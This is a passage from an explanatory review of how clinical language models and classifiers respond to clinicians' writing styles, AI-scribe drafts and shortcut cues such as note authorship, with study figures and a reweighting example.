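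In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) reworded 200 medical questions and used several checks to discard versions whose meaning had changed. Among the 16 open models tested, medical models were not consistently more stable than general ones. How much a model's confidence varied between versions was only weakly related to whether its answer changed, so a model may change its answer even when its confidence stays about the same.

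None of these studies varies the writing style of individual caregivers. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) comes closer, with variations such as "HR" for heart rate or a reading without its unit. Liu and colleagues, whose models rewrote millions of notes, also wrote prompts for strictly formal clinical language, simpler English and rearranged sentences. But these are general formats and registers, not the style of any particular doctor.

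The ten clinicians' summaries of the same 30 charts would allow a more direct test. A prompted model would not have been trained on these clinicians' patients, so if its diagnosis differed between summaries of the same chart by more than it usually varies between runs, the difference would have to come from the clinicians' wording or from what they left out.

### Local notes bring the link back

A hospital that wants a model to follow its own coding habits may fine-tune one, which means continuing the model's training on local notes and labels. The model then learns from the same data as any other classifier, so with the 90/10 split between doctors A and B, training will again favour using the author to predict the diagnosis. Ding and colleagues found some dependence on the source of a note even when they trained only a logistic regression on vectors from Llama 2.

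A model that can already interpret medical text well may relearn the link between author and diagnosis more weakly, because the author's identity adds no information when the note states the diagnosis and the model can recognize it.

Fine-tuning can also make a model depend on familiar wording. *RetiJev* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that grade eye disease from synthetic notes. A small fine-tuned model was right 99.6% of the time on notes worded like its training notes, but only 83.0% and 78.1% on two sets with different wording. The accuracy of a prompted model with 27 billion parameters fell less, from 87.2% to 84.7% and 83.3%.

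The group trained its main models partly on paraphrased notes with unchanged labels, and these models beat the 27-billion-parameter model on this kind of task by at least 10.4 points. So fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model brittle if the training notes vary enough. But wording was unrelated to disease in these notes, so the experiment doesn't show whether paraphrasing would stop a model from learning which clinicians see which patients.

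Putting local examples in the prompt carries a similar risk. Suppose a hospital with the 90/10 split shows a model ten notes, drawn at random, with their diagnoses. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten have the usual pairing of doctor and condition, in which case the examples would fit the rule "A's style means ill" perfectly. Software that chooses the most similar past notes could make this worse, because a note by A will tend to resemble A's other notes, and 90% of those are about ill patients.

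It is an open question whether a model would follow such a pattern, and none of these experiments tests it. As a precaution, though, the hospital can include one patient with the condition and one without it for every author in the prompt, which takes only a handful of notes.

### Software that drafts the notes

Language models also write notes. An AI scribe is software that drafts a clinical note from a recorded visit for the clinician to check and sign. Citing two studies from 2025, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) describe scribes and automatic summaries in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* as widely accessible and in many cases already used at scale. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues mention that Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, has deployed GPT-4 to help with patient messages and notes. The share of notes that software drafts determines how much a classifier's training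 data will change, but neither statement gives that share.

Arihisa, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles*, compared physicians' notes with notes written by general-purpose models. They had 35 psychiatrists and 24 internists write first-visit notes on two invented patients, one with depression and one with schizophrenia. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and two smaller models wrote notes on the same patients, both in the role of a psychiatrist and in the role of an internist.

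Every model wrote longer notes than the physicians did. Ignoring ties, a model's note would be longer than a randomly chosen physician's note on the same patient at least 93% of the time. The models' notes were also more repetitive and had a narrower vocabulary.

To compare structure, the researchers counted the edits needed to turn one note into another. The table gives the insertions, relative to the length of the note:

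| Pair of notes | Insertions |
|---|---|
| Two psychiatrists | 2.41 |
| Two internists | 2.20 |
| A psychiatrist and an internist | 3.89 |
| A psychiatrist and a model in that role | 20.81 |
| An internist and a model in that role | 36.20 |
| A model as psychiatrist and a model as internist | 0.25 |

These figures mostly reflect note length, and very short physicians' notes can raise the averages. Still, two physicians in the same specialty differed far more than two models in different roles did.

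The specialties also differed less in vocabulary when models wrote the notes. Arihisa's group measured the variety of terms used for a depressive state. The psychiatrists' variety was equivalent to using about nine terms equally often, and the internists' to using four. For the models, the figures were about six and five. The difference between models and physicians may come from the small number of model notes, because the models' variety fell largely within the physicians' range when the researchers drew equally small samples of physicians' notes. The models' notes were still more repetitive under the same check.

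There were few model notes, and the paper counts them inconsistently. The methods section lists eight, but four models writing about two patients in two roles should produce 16. Adding 16 to the 118 physicians' notes gives 134, which the abstract reports as the number of physicians' notes. The models worked from written cases that GPT-4o had helped to draft, and nobody edited their notes. A scribe works from a conversation, and the clinician can correct the draft, so real scribe notes may vary more than these did.

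A prompted model may process notes written by software differently from notes written by people. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested this with 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, which predates such software. They inserted extra notes into each record, had a model write the hospital-course section of the discharge summary, and scored it by the word sequences it shared with the clinician's version. When half of the record was inserted text, it made no difference whether that text was copied from human notes or reworded from them by AI. Inserting AI-written summaries instead of the reworded notes lowered the score by 0.92 points. This effect is small, and it came from what the summaries included, not from their wording.

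The same group had software add an unconfirmed diagnosis to a note, phrased as a possibility. The main model repeated it in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. When a different model wrote the additions, the rates were 10.2% and 8.3%, apparently because its additions were shorter. A clinician reviewed 24 of the additions and considered only 14 unsupported. The task was summarising, but a diagnosis classifier could presumably make the same mistake, at a rate that would depend partly on which software had drafted the note.

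### A weaker personal trace and a new clue

If scribes make clinicians' notes more alike, the author will be harder to recognise. With the 90/10 split, the earlier formula shows that a program that recognises the right doctor 90% of the time can predict the condition from the author's trace with 82% accuracy, compared with 75% from the medical sign. If uniform drafts reduced recognition to 60%, the trace would give only 58% accuracy, and the best classifier would use the sign instead.

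This is an inference from the Japanese comparison, which didn't include scribes or try to identify authors. Clinicians would still decide what to ask, what to examine and what to correct in the draft, so some of their habits would remain. A hospital could measure the change by training a program to recognise its clinicians from their notes and comparing the program's accuracy before and after they start using a scribe.

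The software can also become a clue itself. Suppose half of the patients in a dataset have heart failure, and a heart clinic adopts scribe software before the rest of the hospital, so that the software drafts the notes of 80% of patients with heart failure and 20% of the others. If the drafts are easy to recognise, a model that predicts heart failure whenever the software drafted the note is right 80% of the time, which again beats the medical sign's 75%.

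Such a clue could be easier to learn than any one doctor's style, because many clinicians' notes would share it. It could also fail more suddenly. A classifier that relied on it would flag every patient, including those without heart failure, if the whole hospital adopted the scribe, and would flag nobody if the heart clinic cancelled its subscription.

Specialty could remain visible even if every clinician used the same product. In the Japanese comparison, the models' notes for the two roles formed separate clusters when grouped by edits, although the researchers judged that the models had not reproduced the real differences between specialties. A scribe with one template for cardiology and another for surgery would presumably make specialty easier to detect. Different hospitals may also buy different products, in which case the software used would indicate where a note came from.

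This clue is easier to correct than thousands of personal styles if the hospital keeps track of which software product and version, if any, drafted each note. The heart-failure example has only four combinations of software use and condition. Reweighting would count each note with an unusual combination 2.5 times and each of the others 0.625 times. But reweighting would fail if software drafted the notes of every heart-failure patient and nobody else, just as it fails when one doctor sees all the ill patients.

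Reweighting also can't help if the software changes the labels. In the MedPerturb study, medical students who read model-written summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more often than those who read the original cases, and recommended tests and referrals about 20% less often. The students were early in their training, and the summaries came from simulated conversations. If practising clinicians responded to scribes' drafts the same way, the software would affect which tests patients had, and therefore which diagnoses were recorded.
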